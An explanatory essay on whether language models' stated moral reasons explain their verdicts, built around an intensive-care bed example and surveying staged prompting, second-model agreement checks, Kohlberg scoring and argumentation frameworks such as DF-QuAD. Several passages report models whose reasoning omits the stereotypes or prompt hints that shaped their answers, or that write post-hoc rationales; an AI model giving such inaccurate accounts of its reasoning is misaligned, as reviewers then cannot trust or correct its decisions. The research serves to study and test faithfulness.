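Sorensen and colleagues' formula shows how much the objection to the weighing matters. In this example, the action is giving the bed to the patient who arrived first, and direction runs from −1 (opposes) to +1 (supports). If clear rules have a relevance of 0.6 and a direction of +1, and equal treatment has a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −0.3, the sum is 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33, which supports the action. If the ethicist changes −0.3 to −0.8, the sum becomes 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.12, and the verdict flips. The threshold is about −0.67, so two people who put the number at −0.2 and −0.5 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both values give the same verdict.

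If the model had explained its judgement in a paragraph of prose, the ethicist could still have made the same point about the ambulance, but the model could then have switched to the clear-rule rationale without anyone noticing. In the staged version, the model has already given clear rules a weight, so a reviewer could see if it raised that weight.

The stages are less helpful for spotting omissions. If the model had left the delay out of its facts, the later steps would still have followed, and nothing in the table would have looked wrong. Sorensen and colleagues asked crowd workers to add any values, rights or duties that GPT-4 had missed, and the workers suggested something 0.35% of the time. The lists may have been nearly complete, or their tidiness may have discouraged people from looking further. We can't tell which from the figure. An expert would do well to write their own list before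 reading the model's.

### Testing staged prompts against simpler ones

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, asked whether this kind of structure improves the verdicts themselves. In the basic task, a model reads a scenario and the name of a value and decides whether the value supports or opposes what happens. They compared four kinds of prompt:

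- The model gives only a label, "support" or "oppose".
- The model reasons freely and then gives a label.
- The model analyses the scenario through a system of values, such as Schwartz's, and gives a label. It then repeats the analysis through an ethical theory, checks whether its view has changed, and gives a final label.
- The model follows a fixed four-step procedure without any named theory. There were six of these, built around step-by-step evaluation, harms and benefits, stakeholders, counterfactuals, consequences and first principles.

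The step-by-step procedure resembles the stages in the bed example. The model identifies the key aspects of the scenario, examines how each fits the value, names the most influential factor and those that hardly mattered, and summarises before giving its label. In the first-principles procedure, the model breaks the scenario into "fundamental truths", relates them to the value and builds a conclusion from them.

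The researchers tested 12 open models, with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on four datasets: 18,387 pairs of values and situations from Value Kaleidoscope, 582 dilemmas from UniMoral, 3,536 questions about duties from the ETHICS benchmark, and 148 short stories from MoralCoT. All the models are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026.

The researchers tested all 32 pairings of four value systems with eight ethical theories on two of the models. Schwartz's values paired with care ethics, a theory centred on empathy and relationships, had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7%. The runner-up had 62.3%, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. First principles did best among the fixed procedures. The researchers then tested first principles and the top pairing on all 12 models.

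After allowing for differences between models and datasets, free reasoning raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points compared with labels alone, Schwartz's values with care ethics raised it by 3.7, and first principles by 7.3. Naming the values and the theory therefore added almost nothing, on average, to free reasoning. The first-principles gain is larger but open to some doubt, because the printed prompt contains a slot for the correct label. Chakraborty and colleagues say they supplied the label only when generating training material. Accuracies of 54% to 79% look too low for models that had been told the answer, so the slot is probably a mistake in the appendix.

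The averages also hide losses. These are the accuracies (%) of five of the models on the Value Kaleidoscope pairs:

| Model | Label only | Free reasoning | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B | 63.3 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.5 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.7 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 72.1 |
| Olmo-32B | 75.4 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

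Olmo-32B scored four percentage points lower when it reasoned with Schwartz's values and care ethics than when it answered without reasoning. Over 18,387 pairs, that is a net loss of more than 700 correct answers. Chakraborty and colleagues discuss such reversals and attribute them to models applying abstract principles too rigidly. The two examples they print, both about scientists deciding whether to publish, don't show this happening, because the staged answers match the correct labels. Their breakdown for Llama 3.2 3B is better evidence, because first-principles reasoning made that model better at spotting when a value opposes an action and worse at spotting when it supports one.

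On the questions about duties, eight of the 12 models scored lower when they reasoned with Schwartz's values and care ethics than when they reasoned freely. A plausible reason is that care ethics directs attention to relationships and context, while the questions are about rules. If so, writing the stages involves a value judgement, which a reviewer will miss by checking only the model's answers at each stage. A hospital that asked its model to consider stakeholders would presumably get different decisions about beds from one that asked its model to consider precedents.

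One of the printed outputs shows the staged format at its best. A doctor has one organ for two patients, a child with a high chance of survival and a renowned scientist, and the model must answer as a particular annotator, a retiree with several illnesses. The model's opening step lists the two patients and the single organ but leaves out the child's high chance of survival. The model then describes a conflict between the child's "emotional appeal" and the scientist's usefulness, so the only reason left for choosing the child is sentiment. It gives the organ to the scientist, which matches the annotator's choice. Anyone who reads the steps can see the omission, but an accuracy score would show only that the answer was correct.

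No human reviewers took part in the study, so its claim that the staged outputs are interpretable is untested.

### Asking a second model whether it agrees

Reading a model's reasoning steps takes time, and some researchers have used another model to check them. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) separated judging a social bias from explaining it. In one of its scenarios, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber. Someone is asked who was not comfortable using the phone and answers "the grandson". The answer is biased because nothing in the story supports it.

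Twelve models first judged scenarios like this from four datasets, answering only "biased" or "unbiased". DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labelled 3.0% of the scenarios unbiased, the lowest share, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest at 33.0%. GPT-4o's share was 11.6%. Every scenario in the test was biased, so a model that always answered "biased" would have made no errors.

Six of the larger models then wrote explanations. Their prompt stated that the scenario exhibits stereotypical bias and asked for a very short explanation. A second model received the scenario and the explanation, with a warning that the explanation might be wrong. It had to work through what the scenario means, whether the explanation fits it and whether the logic holds, and then write AGREE or DISAGREE. Liu and Chu call the proportion of AGREE answers "model agreeability".

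Agreement did not vary significantly with which of the six models had written the explanation. When checking explanations, GPT-3.5 agreed significantly less often than the other models. Models also tended to rank their own explanations higher than other models ranked them, most clearly DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Agreement from another model can show that an explanation is competent. GPT-4o-mini agreed with about 91% of GPT-4o's explanations but only 16% of those from OPT-1.3B, a small older model. After OPT-1.3B was trained on GPT-4o's explanations, the figure rose to 74.5%. A hospital could reasonably use such a check to discard explanations that are off-topic or contradict themselves, and to send disputed ones to a person.

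Liu and Chu's study can't show that an explanation reports why a model reached its verdict, because the explaining model was given the verdict from the start. When asked to judge, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 22.4% of the biased scenarios unbiased, but the explanation prompt gave it no option to call a scenario unbiased. Liu and Chu report a "faithful" score of 97% for the retrained OPT-1.3B, but the score comes from a classifier trained to tell whether an explanation belongs to its scenario, so it measures relevance rather than faithfulness.

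Agreement also doesn't show that the verdict is right. The checking models were never given a well-written case for calling a biased scenario unbiased, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed with that too. The human check has the same gap. Three graduate students rated 100 explanations as strong, weak or unrelated and were almost unanimous that the quality was high, but their instructions had told them that the scenarios were biased. In the bed case, a second model would quite possibly write AGREE under both the fairness rationale and the clear-rule one. Models also favour their own explanations, so a pipeline in which one model both writes and approves the reasons is a weaker check than it seems.

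### Visible steps and the making of the verdict

The main weakness of the staged view, which applies to any reasoning trace, is that the steps a reviewer sees may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Sometimes the verdict clearly does not follow from the steps. Chakraborty and colleagues print an output in which Llama 3.2 3B considers whether the value of well-being supports removing a tumour. The model writes that removal reduces the risk of death and is a positive action, adds that treatment can be painful, and then selects "oppose". A reviewer would notice that mismatch, but it is more worrying when the steps fit the verdict perfectly and something else determined it.

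Vijjini and colleagues found a likely example when they took about 300 posts about conflicts between romantic partners and swapped the partners' genders, leaving the stories otherwise unchanged. When prompted to reason in stages, GPT-3.5 blamed male narrators in 27.9% of cases and female narrators in 20.2%. In those stages the model summarises the post and describes each side's actions, so a reviewer who read them would have no particular reason to suspect that gender had affected the verdict. The closing prompt also has the model state its decision and then support it, which makes the rationale post-hoc even though other stages came before it.

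Training can widen the distance between a model's stated reasoning and how it reached its judgement. Chakraborty and colleagues gave two large models the correct labels, had them write staged reasoning that led to those labels, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on the results, which improved its accuracy. One question was whether respect for life supports putting an injured deer out of its misery. Before training, Llama argued that benevolence favours ending the deer's suffering. After training, it argued that benevolence favours keeping the deer alive, which fits the correct label, "oppose". The model had used the same value to argue for both sides, and the reasoning it learned to imitate was written to reach a known answer.

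Supporters of stages can partly answer this objection by designing the system so that the verdict depends on the steps. In Sorensen and colleagues' formula, the verdict is the sum of the scores, so nothing can affect it except through them. The scores themselves still need explaining. Kaleido can write a sentence about why a value bears on an action, but that sentence is a separate output and plays no part in the sum. A reviewer who asks why equal treatment received −0.3 therefore still gets a post-hoc explanation, though of one number instead of a whole judgement.

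They can also reply that sound steps justify a verdict regardless of what produced it. If the doctor accepts the facts and the ethicist accepts the weighing, the committee has a good argument for giving the bed to the patient who arrived first, and may adopt it as its own. That seems right for a single case, provided that experts given separate steps do find the faults in them. Whether they do is an empirical question, both for bed allocation and for the review of value concerns in software. But a good argument in one case gives no assurance about the next. To get that assurance, someone has to change the input or a step and see whether the verdict changes too, as researchers have begun to do.

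## The view that stated reasons do not explain the judgement

If asked to defend giving an intensive-care bed to the patient who arrived first, a language model will write a good defence, and it will probably defend giving it to the other patient equally well. Sceptics conclude that a model's rationale shows how well it can argue but is poor evidence of why it chose one patient over the other.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had models reason step by step about questions designed to expose social stereotypes. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning often defended a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype that had influenced it. Chen and colleagues later found much the same in newer models trained to reason at length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that hints in the prompt clearly changed those models' answers, but the reasoning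 seldom mentioned the hints.

Both findings concern why the *model* answered as it did. When a model speaks for the retired teacher on the invented ethics committee, a reviewer may also want to know whether the reasons it gives explain why the *teacher* would decide that way.

### Predicting, narrating and explaining a decision

The most careful statement of the sceptics' case is about explaining people. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues roughly as follows:

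1. Predicting a decision, giving a rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements. An explanation has to track whatever produced, constrained or shaped the decision.
2. Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has found the cause, because several mechanisms can lead to the same choices.
3. A plausible rationale doesn't show it either, because a reason can convince readers without having played any part in the decision.
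4. Reasoning that improves predictions is better evidence, but a model may have written it to fit an answer. Even if it reports the model's own computation faithfully, the person may have decided in some other way.
5. A system could therefore predict accurately, sound plausible and produce useful reasoning without explaining anything.
6. Researchers who say that models explain decisions mostly offer evidence of accurate prediction, plausible rationales or useful reasoning.

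So language models should not yet get credit for explaining people's decisions.

Defenders of personas most need to answer the fourth premise, and the evidence for it is good. The pilot by Joshi and colleagues showed that invented reasons can predict people's answers almost as well as the people's own reasons do. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate final answers. Asking for reasons may even change the verdict. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which reports an experiment on affordable housing, warns that a rationale can be coherent and fit the final answer even if asking for it changed that answer.

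The sixth premise describes a young field and could stop being true, which is why Wang's conclusion contains the word "yet". Wang also grants that models can predict, put possible reasons into words, and suggest mechanisms for others to test.

A pragmatist would object that an explanation is whatever helps a person understand, dispute or act on a decision. Wang accepts this for text written for users, but considers it a weaker claim than saying that the text explains the decision. The weaker claim is enough for a committee that only wants a justification, but the committee needs Wang's stronger kind of evidence if it plans to treat the rationale as the teacher's opinion while the teacher is on holiday.

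### What would earn the credit

Wang sets a standard with four requirements, and the bed case shows how demanding they are. Suppose a research team says its model explains the teacher's votes.

The team would have to state what the model has got right, which might be the teacher's values, the rule the teacher follows or the facts the teacher attends to. A specific claim such as "The teacher goes by the admission log" is much easier to prove wrong than a rationale that mentions fairness, clear rules and public trust, because one of those three will fit almost anything the teacher does.

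The team would also have to rule out simpler alternatives, the obvious one being a model that receives the teacher's verdict and then makes up reasons for it. That model would also produce the clear-rule rationale on request, so the team's model has to succeed in a case where this one would fail.

The evidence then has to suit the claim. The misdirected ambulance is a good test of the claim that the teacher bases the vote on the log, because the delay should leave the vote unchanged. For a claim about which facts the teacher attends to, a record of what the teacher looked up, and in what order, would be better evidence. Wang would also accept a trial on artificial decision-makers whose rule the researchers already know, to see whether the rule can be recovered from the model's account. Where nobody can run an experiment, natural experiments or data collected over time may serve instead.

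Finally, the team must limit its claim to what it tested. Success with this teacher and this kind of case would not show that models explain moral decisions in general.

Wang's example comes from research on gambling, where a model may predict people's choices and attribute them to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If loss aversion is the real cause, describing the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains should shift people's choices predictably. Wang sets no numerical threshold because a measure that suits gambles may be useless for moral judgements.

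Few hospitals could gather such evidence about a committee member who votes on a handful of cases a year. Under this standard, most rationales that personas produce would remain hypotheses about the people they represent. That seems a fair description, and a committee can still use a hypothesis by asking the teacher whether it is true.

### People rationalise too

One reply is that the teacher may not know the answer. Wang's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a 1977 paper in which Nisbett and Wilson showed that healthy people routinely give plausible reasons for their choices that don't reflect how they made them. It also cites later experiments in which researchers secretly switched what a person had chosen, and people gave convincing reasons for an option they had not picked. If a committee accepts the teacher's reasons despite this, it seems unfair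 to reject the model's.

Wang replies that psychologists do not take people's reports at face value, so the comparison is a reason to test both people's and models' reports. This is a good answer for scientists, but it is less helpful to a committee that routinely accepts its members' reasons without testing them.

A better reason to treat the two differently is that people's stated reasons commit them in later cases, even if people may have little more insight into their decisions than models do. A member who argues for going by the log can expect colleagues to bring it up at the next meeting, when the log favours someone else. A model's reasons don't bind it in this way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input from one run to the next.

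### Scoring models on Kohlberg's stages

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that models' moral explanations are largely a learned style, whereas Wang's argument is about what evidence would show.

They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme, which sorts people's reasons for moral choices into six stages of development. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Someone who says Heinz shouldn't steal it because he would go to prison is reasoning at Stage 1. Someone who argues that everyone needs to obey the law is reasoning at Stage 4, and someone who argues that the right to life outweighs property is reasoning at Stage 5 or 6. The stage depends on the reason rather than the choice, so a person can defend either choice at any stage.

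Thirteen models responded to six dilemmas: the Heinz dilemma, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. The models ranged from Ministral 8B to DeepSeek V3.1 and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each dilemma three times under each of three prompts, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned every response to a stage, with no human raters involved.

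| Stage | Typical reason | Models' responses | Human adults (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as rights | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | 5% |

The exact split is uncertain because these figures, which are the study's overall totals, don't match its breakdown by model. In the breakdown, only two of the 13 models gave Stage 4 responses, at about 11% each, which would put Stage 4 below 2% overall. Most responses are at Stages 5 and 6 in both the totals and the breakdown.

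The pattern hardly changed with the model, the prompt or the problem. Average scores by model ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B. By prompt, they ranged from 5.20 for direct answers to 5.61 for the moral philosopher, and by problem, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley.

Kasat and colleagues' hypothesis, which they call moral ventriloquism, is that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning during alignment training, when developers reward responses that people or other models judge good. In their account, raters score talk of dignity and rights highly, so models learn to produce it without going through the development that such talk reflects in people.

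### From a uniform style to absent reasoning

Kasat and colleagues infer from the flat scores that models aren't reasoning about the dilemmas. They argue that a system that reasoned about different problems would not respond to them identically.

But the responses weren't identical. They had similar stage scores, which measure the type of reason someone gives and little of its content. In the bed case, one response might argue that age doesn't weaken anyone's claim to the bed, and another that the younger patient shouldn't lose out because an ambulance went to the wrong address. Both could score 5 or 6, though they favour different patients. A person who argued from principle in all six dilemmas would have the same flat profile, and we wouldn't usually conclude that they had stopped thinking.

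The models' choices did depend on the problem. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas and nearly always followed it in the doctor's dilemma, with Heinz and the lifeboat in between. Kasat and colleagues remark that the dilemma, not the model, drove the choice. Their other measure of uniformity is a correlation, which they report as above 0.90 for every model, but one of their own charts shows a notably low value for DeepSeek V3.1, so this measure is doubtful too.

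A mismatch between reasons and choices would support the sceptics more directly. Kasat and colleagues report such a mismatch, which they call moral decoupling, in some models, chiefly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all the models, however, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported mismatch is also questionable, because their breakdown by model treats breaking the rule as the principled choice. Following a rule for a Stage 5 reason can be coherent, as when a doctor tells the truth out of respect for the patient's autonomy.

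The part of the hypothesis about alignment training has the least support. The study included no model without such training for comparison. The closest was Qwen3-30B Coder, which Kasat and colleagues describe as having less moral training and scoring lower, but its average of 5.33 was above GPT-4o's 5.22. They acknowledge that the inference is correlational, and that the scoring may be partly circular, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what alignment training rewards and the judge models had the same kind of training.

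Reviewers can still use a narrower finding. If nearly every rationale appeals to high principle, such language can't help them tell a good judgement from a bad one. This uniformity may also be a problem for personas. About half of adults reason mainly from rules and social order, and the retired teacher sounds like one of them. A model that makes everybody argue like a philosopher would misrepresent such people, although Kasat and colleagues tried only one role, a moral philosopher.

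### The facsimile problem

A sceptic can still explain why the models' choices varied from one dilemma to the next. All six dilemmas are classics, and a model trained on many discussions of the trolley problem could repeat the usual answer and reasons without working anything out.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The problem is that the evidence doesn't settle which is happening, so some models may be reasoning.

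It also suggests how to get better evidence. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the proposals with comments from Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on them with Haas. Testers should write questions that are new to every model, and one of the team's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They should ask the same question in several wordings and formats. They should also vary both details that matter morally, such as whether a lie protects a surprise party, and details that don't, such as the day of the week on which the lie is told.

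In the intensive-care bed case, a tester could remove the ambulance delay from one version and change the day of the week in another. A model that responds to reasons might change its verdict in the first version and should keep it in the second. Quantitative tests of faithfulness build on the same idea. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but allows that future ones might be.

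Some sceptics think the way language models work already shows that their stated reasons do not explain their judgements. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model as taking a random walk through a network of words, choosing each step by probabilities learned from text. On their account, an apparent conclusion is just where the walk ends. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language takes the place of judgement and people feel they know something without having evaluated it.

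The warning about readers is worth taking seriously, but the argument about models is too broad. It would apply equally to a model that writes a valid mathematical proof, which also picks one word after another by learned probabilities. That description leaves out how the model computes those probabilities, and any sensitivity to moral reasons would have to be in that computation.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the sceptics have also underrated what models can do. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Models' free responses had covered only about 60–75% of the points on these checklists. When Zhu and Lazar had models write their own checklists for 100 dilemmas, those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

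This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations that bear on a case, but weaker evidence of reasoning. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B covered 86%, more than Gemini, so the task may require little more than familiarity with the usual considerations, which a facsimile would have. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

### Holding a model to its reasons

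One can also reply to the sceptics while accepting that nobody can tell where a model's reasons come from. A reviewer can still question the model about those reasons, as a committee would question a member, and check whether its answers are good. A defence that rests on a false premise or contradicts itself fails, however the model reached its verdict.

Evaluators seldom do this. Snoswell and colleagues, whose findings *Position* (2026) summarises, found that studies of models' moral justifications typically rely on surface checks or subjective ratings and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned the questioning into a procedure with four phases:

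1. A model reads a dilemma and produces its reasoning, a verdict and a justification addressed to the reader.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the type of argument from a catalogue by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors. Each type comes with critical questions that could defeat it, and the judge rewrites them to fit the case.
3. The original model answers the questions.
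4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the answers on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give sufficient grounds for it. They score each answer separately and then the defence as a whole.

The procedure runs once on the reasoning and once on the justification. If the clear-rule rationale for the bed went through the procedure, the judge would probably classify it as an argument from an established rule. The model might then have to specify whether the rule was meant to cover patients delayed by an ambulance service, whether it conflicts with another hospital rule, and whether this case deserves an exception. Its answers would give the committee specific claims to hold the model to, which the original paragraph did not.

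Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. Average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 0.5 means a defence partly meets the criteria. Answers were almost always relevant. Defences that failed usually gave insufficient grounds. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and human reviewers settled the other 352.

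Failure rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 50.6% for Llama 3.3 and 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of Llama's failures came from trouble separating its reasoning from its answer. Claude's weak defences mostly qualified a claim without abandoning it, and across all the models, low-scoring defences contained more words such as "might" and "could". But a committee might well want a model to become less sure when someone asks about the ambulance. Henselmans and colleagues accept that their scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one, so the failure rates are not a reliable ranking of moral reasoning.

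The comparison between reasoning and justification matters more to reviewers, who often see only the justification. In at least one dilemma in five, a model's justification used a different type of argument from its reasoning. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would think the models give more weight to outcomes than their reasoning suggests. A single judge model classified the arguments, and some of the differences may be noise in its labels.

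The reasoning was also slightly easier to defend than the justification, by at most 0.03 points on the criteria for individual answers. That gap may come from the set-up, since models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justification. This comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis is false for these dilemmas. On that version, an imitation fails as soon as someone probes its individual steps. The result is evidence against this, but a better imitation would also pass such questioning. Walton's questions are standard in the study of argument, and a model could have learned to answer them the same way it learned to write the arguments. The questions also contained no new facts about the case, so they did not test whether a good objection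 would change the verdict.

A model that defends its verdict well may still give a different one when the scenario is reworded. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a companion study of the same nine models, tested them as agents in three simulated jobs, one of which was monitoring a factory for chemical leaks. The researchers reworded each scenario in five ways that left every morally relevant detail unchanged. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed the share of runs with a given verdict by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

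GPT-5.4, which had defended its verdicts best, shifted by up to 97 points and had the lowest overall coherence score. The tasks were different, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, a committee that gets excellent answers from such a model about the bed should reword the case and ask again before relying on the verdict.

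## The view that a judgement should be tied to reasons a reviewer can check or change

Someone who agrees with the sceptics that a model's stated reasons don't explain its verdict can still think better design could fix this. If a rationale is unreliable because nothing connects it to the verdict, developers can try to build the connection. For the intensive-care bed, they could have a fixed formula compute the verdict from a list of arguments. They could also work out rules from a model's past verdicts and test them on new verdicts, or train the model until it describes its decisions accurately.

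The usual aim is to make judgements contestable. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a contestable system needs to explain itself, interact with the person who objects, and correct itself when an objection succeeds, and that the person needs grounds for objecting. In its example, a bank refuses loans to people without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who knows only that the break mattered can dispute the refusal, but one who can see the rule can object that it penalises parental leave, and a regulator can object to it on behalf of all applicants.

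The younger patient's family could likewise dispute the verdict, the weight given to the admission log in this case, or the hospital's policy of using the log. With an ordinary chatbot, they could only type their objection and hope it had some effect.

### Computing a verdict from arguments

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a model propose one argument for a claim and one against it. The model can then do the same for each of those arguments. In separate prompts, it rates how convincing each argument is. A fixed formula, rather than the model, combines the ratings into a final score, and the system accepts the claim if that score is above 0.5.

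The resulting structure is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It is "bipolar" because one argument can either attack or support another. Formally, it has four parts,

⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, *τ*⟩,

where *A* is a finite set of arguments, *R*⁻ lists which arguments attack which, and *R*⁺ lists which support which. No pair of arguments appears in both lists. The function *τ* gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the others have had any effect.

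One standard formula for computing the final strengths is DF-QuAD. For an argument with base score *v*₀, it first combines the strengths of the attackers (*a*₁, *a*₂, …) and of the supporters (*s*₁, *s*₂, …):

*v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

*v*ₛ = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

An argument without attackers has *v*ₐ = 0, and one without supporters has *v*ₛ = 0. The final strength *σ* is then

*σ* = *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if support is stronger, and

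*σ* = *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) otherwise.

The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works up to the claim. Support raises a score towards a maximum of 1, and attack lowers it towards a minimum of 0.

### The intensive-care bed before and after an objection

Let the claim be that the bed should go to the patient who arrived first, with a neutral base score of 0.5. Suppose the model knows about the misdirected ambulance and proposes three arguments:

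- **Clear rule (supports, 0.6):** Staff and families can check the admission log.
- **Fairness (supports, 0.5):** The order of arrival favours neither patient in advance.
- **Ambulance error (attacks, 0.7):** The younger patient came second only because the ambulance went to the wrong address.

The combined support is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80, and the attack is 0.70. The claim's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.55, so the system accepts it and the bed goes to the patient who arrived first.

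The clinical ethicist objects to the fairness argument because the order of arrival did favour one patient once the ambulance went astray. She lowers the argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.1. Support falls to 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64, and the claim's score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.64) = 0.47. The system now rejects the claim, as it would have done for any strength below 0.25.

The table adds two further changes, each starting from the ethicist's version.

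| Version | Support | Attack | Claim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original ratings | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| The ethicist lowers fairness to 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| A colleague also attacks the ambulance argument, with strength 0.5, because staff can't verify such errors at night | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The model had listed the clear-rule argument twice, in different words | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

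The colleague's objection halves the strength of the ambulance argument and restores the original verdict. Anyone can see which objection changed the verdict and dispute it. However, the last row shows that repeating a reason in other words gives it extra force, so reviewers have to look for duplicates as well as errors.

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's score, and strengthening one on the other side never raises it. But a change may have no effect. If one supporter already has a strength of 1, for example, the others make no difference. Another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

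*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts this method into a web page. Users can adjust an argument's strength with a slider or add their own arguments, and the system recalculates the verdict. The app allows only two layers of arguments below the claim, to avoid overloading users.

### Where the strengths come from

Like Sorensen and colleagues' sum, the formula ties the verdict to the listed scores, but it makes the verdict less accurate. On claims drawn from medical exam questions, Freedman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly, but only 74–76% of the time when the verdict depended only on the arguments.

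Accuracy recovered to 80–83% when the model also rated the claim itself and the formula used this rating as the claim's base score. That rating is an unexplained verdict, which the arguments were supposed to replace. In the bed example, the formula would start from the model's unexplained rating of who should get the bed. All the tests used claims with known answers, so the loss for value judgements is unknown.

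The argument strengths are also the model's own unexplained ratings. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt such ratings. The study gave models arguments that earlier research had classed as strong or weak, and concluded that the models could not assess argument strength accurately. Freedman and colleagues expect people's ratings to vary widely too. So the ethicist's 0.1 is no more objective than the model's 0.5, though she can at least defend it to the committee.

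One remedy is to have domain experts decide which of a language model's proposed arguments to accept. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a system for this, in which the experts and the model build an agreed argument structure together. A study with experts found that similar structures could result from very different reasoning and divisions of labour. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from a diagram of the bed case whether the committee had thought hard about the ambulance or just accepted what the model suggested.

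Reviewers can also misuse their control. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each attack or support a weight for its relevance, and presents an algorithm that measures how sensitive a claim's strength is to each weight, then adjusts the weights until the claim reaches the strength the user wants. With the model's original ratings for the bed, a small change in the weight of the ambulance argument moves the claim's score 3.5 times as far as the same change for the fairness argument. A committee could use this to decide what to discuss first, but someone who had already picked a patient could use it to find which weight to change to favour that patient. Requiring a written reason for each change would make such misuse harder to hide.

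### Making a correction last

In these systems, the ethicist's correction applies to one case. When the next two patients need a bed, the model writes and rates new arguments, and may give fairness 0.5 again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, designed a system called ArgEval to make corrections carry over. It builds its frameworks in advance, from policy documents:

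1. A model reads the documents and lists the options they discuss.
2. For each option, the model writes and rates arguments for and against. It gives each argument a condition that a computer can check, such as a limit on the patient's age.
3. When a case arrives, a model extracts the relevant facts from the description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores the option from the rest.

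In the bed example, the ambulance argument would become a permanent part of the framework but apply only when an ambulance error had occurred. If the ethicist raised the argument's strength, the change would affect every later case with such an error, but no others.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines as the policy documents. They created 360 fictional patients who differed in age, general fitness, tumour location, one molecular marker and sex. Using rules reviewed by a clinical oncologist, they labelled each of nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels.

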